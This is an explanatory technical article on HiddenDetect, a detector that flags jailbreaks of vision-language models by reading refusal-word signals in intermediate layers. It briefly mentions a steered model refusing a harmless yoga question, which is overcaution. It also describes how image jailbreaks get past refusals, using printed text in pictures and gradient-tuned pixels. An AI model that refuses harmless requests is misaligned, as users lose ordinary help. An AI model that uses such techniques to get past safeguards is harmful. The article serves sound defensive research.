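# Training-free jailbreak detection in vision-language models by projecting layer states onto a refusal vector

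## What the detector does and what it reads inside the model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. One defence is to check each request before the model answers it, but many such checks need a second model or a trained classifier.

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that uses the VLM's own intermediate computations. At each layer, it measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards words typical of refusals. It adds up the measurements over some of the layers and flags the request if the total passes a threshold. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, posted the paper in February 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational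 Linguistics meeting in Vienna.

### From a picture and a question to the first word

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because Jiang and colleagues tested their detector on three VLMs, including its successor, LLaVA-1.6. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model.

The image encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector for each square. This gives 576 image tokens, the same count that *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports for a single 336-pixel view.

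The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they come from a different network with its own coordinates. The two-layer connecting network maps them into the language model's word-vector space, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. The language model can then process each image square like a word. It joins the projected image tokens and the tokens of the typed question into one sequence and generates its reply token by token. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes this procedure for the same architecture.

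The language part of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers. Each layer holds one vector of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, for every token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage from layer $l$ to the next, at position $i$, as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

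The attention term (Attn) brings in information from positions 1 to $i$, and the second term (MLP) transforms each position separately. Therefore, only the last position of the prompt can draw on the entire prompt, both image and text. In a chat model, this position usually holds a marker that the software adds after the user's message to open the assistant's turn.

At the end of the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state $h$ at the last position into one score, a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary: $z = W_U h$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

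$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", logits of 3, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the model would most likely begin with "Sorry". In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) note that models tend to open their refusals of quite different harmful requests with the same stock phrase, and that the success of jailbreaks suggests the opening token largely decides whether the reply is safe. They therefore read each layer at the last prompt position, where the model predicts the first token of its reply, and Jiang and colleagues later did the same.

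Newer VLMs keep this basic design with some changes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an image encoder, a connecting network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token, and a language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language layers. This adapts DeepStack, which instead feeds higher-resolution crops of the image into later layers. A detector can still read the last prompt position in such models, but image information enters at several depths, so there is little reason to expect the layers that work for LLaVA to work for them.

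### How a picture can carry a jailbreak

Suppose a model reliably refuses a typed request for help with some crime. An attacker can put the name of the crime in an image as printed words and type a message that contains nothing objectionable. A filter that checks only the typed message will miss the attack, but the model can read the words in the image and still receives the whole request.

Other attackers alter the picture's pixels. They use the model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output, to compute small changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The picture still looks like an ordinary photograph to a person, but the changes pass through the encoder and the projection to the language layers, where they push the hidden states away from refusal.

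Jiang and colleagues found that signs of refusal peak in later layers when a request is a jailbreak, and later still when it includes a generated picture. They hypothesize that the delay comes from the extra work of merging image and text. An attack only has to change the model's output, so traces of refusal may remain in earlier layers for a detector to use.

### Reading unfinished layers with the logit lens

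A model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only to the last layer's hidden state. The logit lens applies it earlier, computing $W_U h_l$ from the hidden state $h_l$ at layer $l$ to find which tokens score highest. The top token is a provisional prediction of the next word. This can work because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, as the equations above show. Halfway through the network, the vector is often already in roughly the same coordinates as the last layer's hidden state.

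The logit lens often gives plausible predictions, but not always. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to do so on two families of open language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, an early layer may represent a feature differently from the last one. The paper's tuned lens addresses this by training a small translation for each layer, but a detector that used it would no longer be training-free. With the plain logit lens, a low refusal reading from a layer could mean either that the model is heading for a helpful answer or that the lens doesn't fit that layer.

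### Where the idea came from

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used it to examine how the language model GPT-2 forms its predictions, in work that was not about safety.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into token predictions, to study refusals in text-only models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained a simple classifier on each layer's hidden state at the last position to tell harmful questions from normal ones. The classifiers did little better than chance on the raw input vectors but were more than 95% accurate within a few layers, even in base models, which had no safety training. With the logit lens, they then found that in models with safety training, but not in base models, the middle layers (roughly 16 to 24) favoured tokens with a negative tone for harmful questions and a positive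 tone for normal ones, and later layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer.

Zhou and colleagues' results on jailbreaks are the most relevant to HiddenDetect, and they are mixed. The classifiers could still separate jailbreaks from both plain harmful questions and normal ones. On Vicuna-7B, accuracy on this three-way task reached 99% by layer 5, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the middle-layer tokens became ambiguous, as if the early recognition of harm no longer led to negative words, and a detector built on refusal words depends on that link. Vicuna-7B, the language part of the LLaVA model that Jiang and colleagues tested, also looks like a hard case. Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently a model's middle layers favoured the same tokens across harmful questions, and Vicuna-7B averaged 0.25, compared with 0.66 for Llama-2-7B-chat.

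Also in June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the space of hidden states governs refusal in 13 open chat models. To find it, they averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one mean from the other. Models stopped refusing harmful instructions when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model refused a question about the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy because changing the internal state changed the behaviour.

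Later work gives good reason to look inside the model for jailbreaks, but makes it less clear that refusal words are the best thing to look for. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals in which the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. A word like "sorry" fits all of these, so it could cause false alarms. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and found that models still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, similarly found a pattern in earlier layers and positions that often survives attacks which suppress the refusal signal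 at the end.

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is a list of a few thousand numbers in hidden-state space, derived from data. The HiddenDetect vector instead has one entry per vocabulary token, so a person can read what it contains. HiddenDetect follows Arditi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues in its ideas, but the preprint cites neither.

### The detector in five steps

1. **Token set.** Collect vocabulary tokens that go with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". This is the refusal token set. Write it as the refusal vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 for each token in the set and a 0 everywhere else.
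2. **Layer scores.** Run the request through the VLM and apply the logit lens to the last prompt position at each layer. The layer refusal score, $F_l$, is the cosine similarity between the lens output at layer $l$ and the refusal vector, a measure of how closely the two point the same way.
3. **Layer band.** With a few safe and unsafe example prompts, find the range of layers where the unsafe ones score clearly higher.
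4. **Band score.** Combine the layer refusal scores over that band into a single number for the request.
5. **Threshold.** Flag the request if the band score is above a chosen value.

The operator chooses the tokens, the band and the threshold once for each model. After that, checking a request takes one pass over the prompt, which the model has to make anyway, plus the lens calculations. For Vicuna-7B, each lens calculation takes about 131 million multiplications (4,096 times 32,000), compared with roughly 7 billion for each prompt token the model processes. The detector reaches its verdict before the model starts to reply. It only flags requests, and the operator decides whether to block them, log them or send them to a person.

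### What "training-free" means

Jiang and colleagues call their method training-free, and it is in the sense that it doesn't change the VLM's weights or fit a classifier. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a classifier to labelled examples at every layer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Safety From Within*, use trained linear probes to pick out the neurons that respond to harmful content and then combine them with a weight for each layer.

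The method relies on a published list of 20 tokens, which counts "sorry" and "Sorry" separately, and a set of 12 example prompts, six unsafe and six safe. One of the safe prompts asks how to make a birthday cake, and another asks which fruit is to the right of the plums in a picture. Jiang and colleagues describe detection "without any retraining or supervision", but the method does use a small amount of supervision, because somebody labelled the 12 prompts and those labels determine the layer band. The operator also has to set the threshold, for which the paper recommends no value, and must be able to read the model's hidden states. Someone running an open-weight model or a company serving its own model can do that, but a customer who only receives text from a commercial service cannot.

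The paper uses the label "training-free" more loosely when it compares methods. It classifies the method of asking GPT-4V to judge a request as not training-free, although that method fits no new weights either. Having less to collect is convenient when a new model comes out, but it does not by itself make a detector more accurate or more robust to an attacker who knows how it works.

### How to judge a detector

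At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags. For example, four attacks might have band scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45, and five harmless inputs might have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | TPR | Harmless inputs flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
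| 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.42 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but eventually flags more innocent users too. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic tests in medicine, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, or equivalently as the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

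The example has four attacks and five harmless inputs, which make 20 pairs. The attack at 0.9 scores higher than all five harmless inputs, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.45 scores higher than three. The attack has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

Jiang and colleagues report their detection results as AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, so they don't state the FPR a user would see. AUROC also depends heavily on the benign set, the harmless inputs whose scores are compared with those of the attacks. In the example, removing the harmless input that scores 0.8 raises the AUROC to 0.94 without any change to the detector, because the attack then scores higher in 15 of the remaining 16 pairs.

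## Choosing the refusal tokens and building the refusal vector

A request's score depends on which words are in the refusal token set. Jiang and colleagues choose these words by looking at what the model writes, and what its layers favour, in response to requests it should refuse.

### The harvesting loop

1. Collect harmful prompts that pair an image with a question, such as a picture of a weapon with the words "How to assemble this?"
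2. Run the model on them, keep its replies and pick out the refusal-related tokens that occur most often. These form the initial set. Jiang and colleagues give "sorry", "unable" and "cannot" as examples.
3. Apply the logit lens at the last prompt position and note the five tokens with the highest logits at each layer.
4. Add any refusal-related tokens among them that the set doesn't yet contain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until hardly any new tokens turn up.
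6. Write the finished set as the refusal vector $r$. With 20 tokens and Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000, it has 20 ones and 31,980 zeros.

Refusals tend to open with the same stock phrases, so a list drawn only from the replies would be narrow. Step 3 is meant to catch the negative words that Zhou and colleagues saw in the middle layers, many of which may never appear in the reply.

Step 4 takes judgement. Suppose the model answers the weapon prompt with "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the five highest tokens at layer 20 are "illegal", "sorry", "the", "danger" and "weapon". "Sorry" is already in the set and "the" is irrelevant. "Illegal" seems to belong, and "danger" is arguable. "Weapon" describes the picture, so it might rank just as high for a tourist's photo of a sword in a museum. A 32-layer model gives up to 160 candidates per prompt. Jiang and colleagues state neither a rule for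 what counts as refusal-related nor the number of prompts they used, so another team using the same method could end up with a different list.

The repetition in step 5 can find new tokens only if each round uses new prompts. The logit lens output doesn't depend on the token set, so a second pass over the same prompts would return the same tokens.

A bigger weakness is that every prompt in the loop is harmful, so a token that ranks high for all sorts of requests can get onto the list if nobody notices that it is common. Running some harmless prompts through step 3 and dropping the tokens that come up there too would fix this with little extra work. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a similar contrast for text models. It measures how much each step inside a layer changes the evidence of refusal, and compares this change between harmful and harmless prompts.

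### The 20 published tokens

Jiang and colleagues print the same list in the appendix of the preprint and of the conference version. The grouping below is by meaning.

| Group | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Regret or apology | sorry, Sorry, unfortunately, unfortunate, sadly | 5 |
| Harm, danger or crime | harmful, dangerous, deadly, illegal, criminal, crim, conspiracy | 7 |
| Warning | warning, caution, alarm | 3 |
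| Disapproval | shouldn, shame | 2 |
| Unclear | contrary, explicit, Subject | 3 |

Some of these could go elsewhere. "Shame" might express regret, as in "it's a shame", and "explicit" probably refers to sexual material. "Crim" and "shouldn" are fragments that tokenisers use to spell longer words. "Shouldn" is "shouldn't" without its ending, and "crim" can begin a word like "criminology".

Only five of the 20 tokens are apologies or expressions of regret, while ten name a harm or warn of one. Few refusals begin with "deadly" or "conspiracy", so these words probably came from the intermediate layers. They could also score high for a harmless question about a poisonous mushroom or a crime novel, so they are a likely source of false alarms.

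"Unable" and "cannot" are missing from the appendix list, although the method section gives them as typical members of the initial set. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. They may have meant the words only as illustrations, or dropped them later because they also occur in ordinary answers ("you cannot divide by zero"). Somebody who rebuilds the detector from the method section therefore gets a different vector from somebody who uses the appendix list.

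The list also covers harms unevenly, with several words for crime and physical danger but none for hatred, fraud or invasion of privacy. Requests of those kinds can still raise the scores of general words such as "harmful" and "sorry", but fewer tokens on the list apply to them.

Every token on the list has the same weight. "Sorry" counts twice because its capitalised form is also listed, and "unfortunate" and "criminal" in effect count twice because each has a close relative on the list. Adding a token can also lower the score. Cosine similarity divides the sum of the listed tokens' logits by the length of the refusal vector, which is $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ tokens, and by the length of the logit vector, which doesn't depend on the list. If 20 tokens have an average logit of 2, their sum divided by $\sqrt{20}$ is 8.94. A 21st token with a logit of 0 lowers this to 8.73, one with a logit of 1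 leaves it almost unchanged at 8.95, and one with a logit of 3 raises it to 9.38. A new token therefore raises the score only if its logit is more than about half the average of the others, and it improves detection only if it raises the score more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

### What the vector measures: refusal, harm or topic

A high score could mean that the model is about to refuse, that it represents the request as harmful, or merely that the request touches on crime or danger. All three are usually true for a plain harmful request, but only some are true in the cases that matter most for detection.

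| Request | Model about to refuse | Model represents harm | Dangerous topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak that works | No | Often | Often |
| Harmless question about a crime | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Harmless request that the model wrongly refuses | Yes | Often not | Often |

A detector needs a signal that is high for the two harmful rows and low for the two harmless ones. Of the three signals, the model's representation of harm comes closest to this.

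The best evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied text-only chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the closing markers that the chat format adds. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when those markers are missing, which suggested that the refusal forms there.

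The hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse it. Harmful requests that the model accepted therefore grouped there with the harmless ones it accepted.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the difference was causal. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though that direction makes a model refuse when the request comes without the question. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness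 and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers described the refusal direction as fairly shallow because it directly elicits the tokens a model uses to refuse.

This is a concern for HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal words at the last prompt position. If that position mostly reflects what the model is about to do, the score should be weakest for the most effective jailbreaks. Because some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harm signal instead. It identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text.

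The danger words may keep the method partly effective, since they could pick up the model's representation of harm even after an attack has suppressed "sorry". But they also respond to topic. Scoring the regret tokens and the danger tokens separately on the four kinds of request in the table could show whether the danger words help. Jiang and colleagues report scores only for the whole list, and their ablation experiments vary the layers but not the tokens.

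*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) supports the separation, with some caveats. It reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the harm direction and the direction that tracks refusal have a cosine similarity of only 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares two directions that separate harmful from harmless text prompts in four chat models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The first comes from the hidden state at the last prompt position, and Arditi and colleagues associate it with refusal. The second comes from taking the largest value of each hidden-state coordinate across the prompt's tokens. The two directions are about 73 degrees apart at the same layer. Because the second tracks the harmfulness of the request, this is not an angle between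 two refusal directions.

An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.29. Two random directions in a space of about 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.03, so these two are still related. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether they are two views of one feature or two separate ones. But each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99, and erasing the last-position direction hardly affected detection with the pooled one. In versions of the models from which others had removed the refusal direction, the AUROC for detecting harmful prompts stayed within 0.003 of the originals, so a model can apparently lose most of its ability to refuse and still represent harm.

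### The alternative: a direction computed from examples

Instead of choosing words, an operator can average hidden states. This is the difference-in-means method, which Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) writes it for each layer $l$ as

$$r_l = \mu_l^h - \mu_l^b, \qquad \mu_l^h = \frac{1}{|D^h|}\sum_{p \in D^h} h_l(p), \qquad \mu_l^b = \frac{1}{|D^b|}\sum_{p \in D^b} h_l(p),$$

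where $D^h$ is a set of harmful prompts, $D^b$ a set of harmless ones, and $h_l(p)$ the hidden state at the last position of prompt $p$.

For example, suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. If two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), their mean is (4, 2). If two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), their mean is (1, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. A new request at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.80 with this direction, and one at (1, 2) has 0.45.

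*Revisiting JBShield* uses these layer-by-layer cosines to test for unusual prompts, so the cosines closely correspond to HiddenDetect's layer refusal scores.

The refusal vector from the word list also defines a direction in hidden-state space. The sum of the listed tokens' logits is

$$r \cdot (W_U h_l) = (W_U^\top r) \cdot h_l,$$

and $W_U^\top r$ is the sum of the 20 rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the listed tokens. HiddenDetect therefore compares every layer with the same sum of word directions (the cosine then rescales the result), while difference-in-means computes a new direction for each layer from that layer's own states. Arditi and colleagues deliberately avoided directions like HiddenDetect's. They excluded late layers when choosing their refusal direction because the candidates there lie close to the output directions of single words, and they wanted something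 more general than a way to make particular words more or less likely.

Difference-in-means needs prompts labelled as harmful and harmless. Arditi and colleagues averaged 128 of each and used another 32 of each to choose among the candidate directions. *HARC* (2026) uses 300 of each, and Llorente-Saguer found no further gain beyond about 50 of each. HiddenDetect uses far fewer example prompts (12), but its harvesting loop also needs an unstated number of harmful prompts and someone to sort the tokens.

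The averaged direction captures whatever differs between the harmful and harmless sets, including confounds. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts from another set almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting. The same could happen with a VLM if most of the harmful examples contain images of printed text and most of the harmless ones contain photographs.

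If the model refuses every harmful example and answers every harmless one, the difference between the two sets confounds harm with refusal. Separating them takes harmful requests that the model answered, which can be hard to find. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), six of the eight models refused almost every harmful request. The choice of token position also helps separate harm from refusal. *HARC* applies the same formula at the end of the instruction to get a harmfulness direction and after the chat markers to get a refusal direction.

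An operator has to recompute an averaged direction for each model, and sometimes for each version of a model. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Google's Gemma-3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the instruction-tuned version's own direction. The loss was much smaller in the other three model families tested.

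The word list is easier to correct because an operator who sees no reason to include "Subject" can delete it without collecting new data. Difference-in-means suits each layer better and doesn't depend on the logit lens working there. It also has better causal support, since Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with it. Applying it takes far less computation, because it skips the lens calculation and needs only 4,096 multiplications per layer for a model the size of Vicuna-7B.

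Neither approach establishes what refusal is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that adding any of its 11 refusal-related directions to a model's hidden states shifts the balance between refusing too much and too little in almost the same way. Detection is harder than steering because a detector must distinguish safety refusals from other refusals.

These results on difference-in-means all come from text prompts, so they don't show which vector works better when the harmful part of a request is in an image. If an operator already has a hundred or so labelled examples, including images, it would be worth computing both vectors and comparing them on the same attacks.

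### "Sorry" against "unfortunately"

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the choice of refusal word in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, though for a different type of detector. Their method, JDJN, trains a classifier on a small set of neurons whose suppression makes a jailbroken model begin its reply with a chosen refusal word. They searched for these neurons in the VLM Janus-Pro, once with "sorry" as the target word and once with "unfortunately".

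On ordinary text prompts, the "sorry" version classified 95.6% correctly and the "unfortunately" version 72.2%. These prompts are all harmless, so the errors are false alarms, at rates of about 4% and 28%. Both words did best on these prompts at the same setting of the cut-off that decides which neurons count, and these figures are from that setting. "Sorry" also scored 9 to 46 percentage points higher at the five other settings.

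The choice of word mattered much less elsewhere. With either word, accuracy was close to 100% on two benign image sets and almost always on two of the three types of attack. On the third type, which alters the pixels of an image, "unfortunately" gave higher accuracy at four of the six settings, but "sorry" was well ahead at the setting the team chose for this model. In most layers, the neurons found with the two words overlapped by more than half.

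Gan and colleagues suggest that "sorry" works better because it is the more common refusal word and so carries more information about jailbreaks. They did not test this explanation, and the choice of word may affect a trained classifier quite differently from a cosine similarity. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that all refusal words deserve equal weight. HiddenDetect weights "unfortunately" and "sorry" equally, and a few hundred harmless prompts would be enough to check whether removing "unfortunately" reduces false alarms.

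### Moving the list to another model

Jiang and colleagues give one list of refusal tokens for the three VLMs they tested, without stating whether they collected tokens from each model. LLaVA-1.6 and CogVLM use Vicuna as their language model and share its vocabulary, while Qwen-VL has its own vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. An operator can reuse the words for a new model but has to look up each word's position in the vector again.

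The lookup can go wrong without producing an error. If the new tokeniser splits "unfortunately" into "un", "fortun" and "ately", code that takes the first piece will put "un" on the list, and "un" also begins "under" and "unique". A fragment is worth keeping only if it is distinctive, as "Crim" probably is.

Capitalisation and leading spaces also matter, because many tokenisers store each variant of a word separately. "Sorry" may have four entries: capitalised or not, with or without a space in front. The published list includes "Sorry" but not "Unfortunately", although a refusal that opens with that word would normally capitalise it, and the printed tokens don't show leading spaces. The safest course is to print the model's top tokens at several layers for a few harmful prompts and copy the variants that occur.

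All 20 tokens are English. A model that also serves Chinese or Arabic speakers will refuse in those languages, and the English tokens may or may not become more prominent in its intermediate layers when it does. The operator can check by running the harvesting loop on harmful prompts in each language users write in.

Models also differ in how they refuse. Arditi and colleagues listed the tokens that typically open a refusal in several families of chat models, and these were mostly "I", as in "I cannot", rather than "sorry". "I" is a poor choice for a detector because many helpful replies also start with it, so the useful tokens for such a model will have to come from the intermediate layers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder still, since their first token opens the reasoning and may be unrelated to whether they will refuse.

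Before relying on a new list, the operator should run a few dozen harmful and harmless prompts and compare each listed token's average logit between the two groups. Tokens whose average is no higher for the harmful prompts should be removed. Some of the harmless prompts should be about crime, medicine and weapons, because otherwise tokens that only reflect the topic will stay on the list.

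## Scoring each layer against the refusal vector

Once the operator has fixed the refusal vector $r$, the detector needs one number per layer for each request. Jiang and colleagues take the cosine similarity between $r$ and the logit-lens output at the last prompt position, $z_l = W_U h_l$. With $k$ refusal tokens, the layer refusal score is

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\|z_l\|\,\|r\|} = \frac{\sum_{t \in R} z_{l,t}}{\sqrt{k}\;\|W_U h_l\|},$$

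where $R$ is the refusal token set.

The numerator is $h_l \cdot d$, where $d = W_U^\top r$ is the fixed direction obtained by summing the refusal words' rows in $W_U$. Computing $d$ requires no labelled examples, because the model already learned the rows of $W_U$ when it was trained to predict words.

The denominator also depends only on the hidden state, since $\|W_U h_l\|^2 = h_l^\top G\, h_l$, where $G = W_U^\top W_U$ is a fixed matrix (4,096 × 4,096 for Vicuna-7B). $F_l$ is therefore a cosine between $h_l$ and a fixed direction, except that the denominator uses the norm of the logits $W_U h_l$ in place of the norm of $h_l$. Doubling $h_l$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the score doesn't depend on the length of $h_l$, which tends to grow from layer to layer.

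### A vocabulary of five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and hidden states with two coordinates. The refusal tokens are "sorry" and "illegal". At some layer, a harmful request gives the hidden state (2, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 2).

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit for the harmful request | Logit for the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| illegal | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
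| sure | (−1, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| cat | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 |

For the harmful request, the refusal logits add up to 7 and the length of the logit vector is $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.20$, so the score is $7/(\sqrt{2} \times 5.20) \approx 0.95$. For the harmless request, the sum is 2, the length is $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.29$ and the score is about 0.27.

The shortcut gives the same numerators. The rows for "sorry" and "illegal" add up to $d = (3, 1)$, whose dot products with the two hidden states are 7 and 2.

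### Why real scores are small

Scores near 1 are an artefact of the tiny vocabulary. Let $V$ be the vocabulary size, $m$ and $s$ the mean and standard deviation of all the logits, and $a$ the mean logit of the refusal tokens. The length of the logit vector is $\sqrt{V}\sqrt{m^2+s^2}$, so

$$F_l = \sqrt{\frac{k}{V}}\;\frac{a}{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}}.$$

With 20 refusal tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the first factor is $\sqrt{20/32000} = 0.025$. If all the logits were equal and positive, the second factor would be 1 and the score would be 0.025. A score of 0.1 requires the refusal tokens' average logit to be four times the root mean square of the logits over the whole vocabulary.

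A model that is almost certain to refuse can score lower than one that is almost certain to comply. Suppose most logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the logit vector has a length of about 358. If "Sorry" has a logit of 25 and the other 19 refusal tokens are at 0, the model will almost certainly begin with "Sorry", but the score is only about 0.016. If "Sure" has a logit of 25 and all 20 refusal tokens are at 4, the model will almost certainly comply, but the score is about 0.05.

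The score therefore responds more to a moderate rise across the whole list than to one dominant word. This could help against jailbreaks, since an attack may change the opening word and still leave many of the listed words slightly raised. The same property makes the score a poor guide to whether the model will refuse.

The cosine between a layer's logits and $r$ also generally can't reach 1. The hidden state has only 4,096 coordinates, so the logit lens can't produce every vector of 32,000 logits. For a random list of tokens, the highest cosine any hidden state could reach is about $\sqrt{4096/32000} \approx 0.36$. The maximum may be higher for a list of related words, because their rows in $W_U$ point in similar directions.

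Scores of a few hundredths are therefore normal, and telling them apart requires enough decimal places. Code that sums the squared logits in the common 16-bit half-precision format can also overflow to infinity and return a score of zero. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504, while the squared length of the logit vector in the example above is about 128,000.

### Adding a constant to every logit

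Adding the same number $c$ to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities, because the resulting factor of $e^c$ cancels in the softmax, but it does change the cosine. In the five-token example, adding 5 to every logit lowers the harmful request's score from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises the harmless one's from 0.27 to 0.58.

The detector could still work if every request had the same offset, although the gap between harmful and harmless requests might shrink. An offset that varies between requests is a bigger problem. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 logits with a standard deviation of 2, and the 20 refusal tokens average 6 above the mean logit for a harmful request and 1 above it for a harmless one.

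| Mean of all logits | Score of the harmful request | Score of the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.011 | −0.017 |
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.028 |

Within each row, the harmful request scores higher. But a harmless request with a mean logit of 4 scores 0.028, while a harmful request with a mean logit of −4 scores 0.011. A threshold low enough to catch that harmful request also flags the harmless one, although the refusal words stand out far more in the harmful request.

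The mean logit can vary between requests and between layers because it is the dot product of the hidden state with the average row of $W_U$. The training loss depends only on the output probabilities, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in the mean. The model never uses the logits that the lens computes at intermediate layers.

The remedy is to subtract the mean logit before taking the cosine, which gives

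$$F_l^{\text{centred}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{V}}\;\frac{a-m}{s}.$$

The centred score is 0.025 times the number of standard deviations by which the average refusal token's logit exceeds the average logit over all tokens. In the five-token example, the centred scores stay at 0.72 and −0.06 when a constant is added to every logit. Centring adds almost no computation, because the operator can subtract the average row from every row of $W_U$ once and reuse the new matrix.

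Until version 4.0.0 in September 2026, TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, centred the unembedding matrix by default when it loaded a model, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Two people who score the same prompt on the same model with different versions of the library could therefore get different cosines, and a threshold set with one version may be wrong for the other.

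Jiang and colleagues use raw logits in their formula, and their ablation experiments don't compare them with centred ones. Centring is the safer default, but it could remove useful information if the mean logit differs between harmful and harmless requests. Scoring a small labelled set both ways would show which works better for a given model.

### The final normalisation

A language model doesn't apply $W_U$ directly to its last hidden state. It first applies a normalisation step, which in Vicuna and other Llama-type models is RMSNorm. This divides the hidden state by its root mean square, $\sigma(h)$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so the model's real logits are

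$$z = W_U\,\frac{g \odot h}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $g$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.

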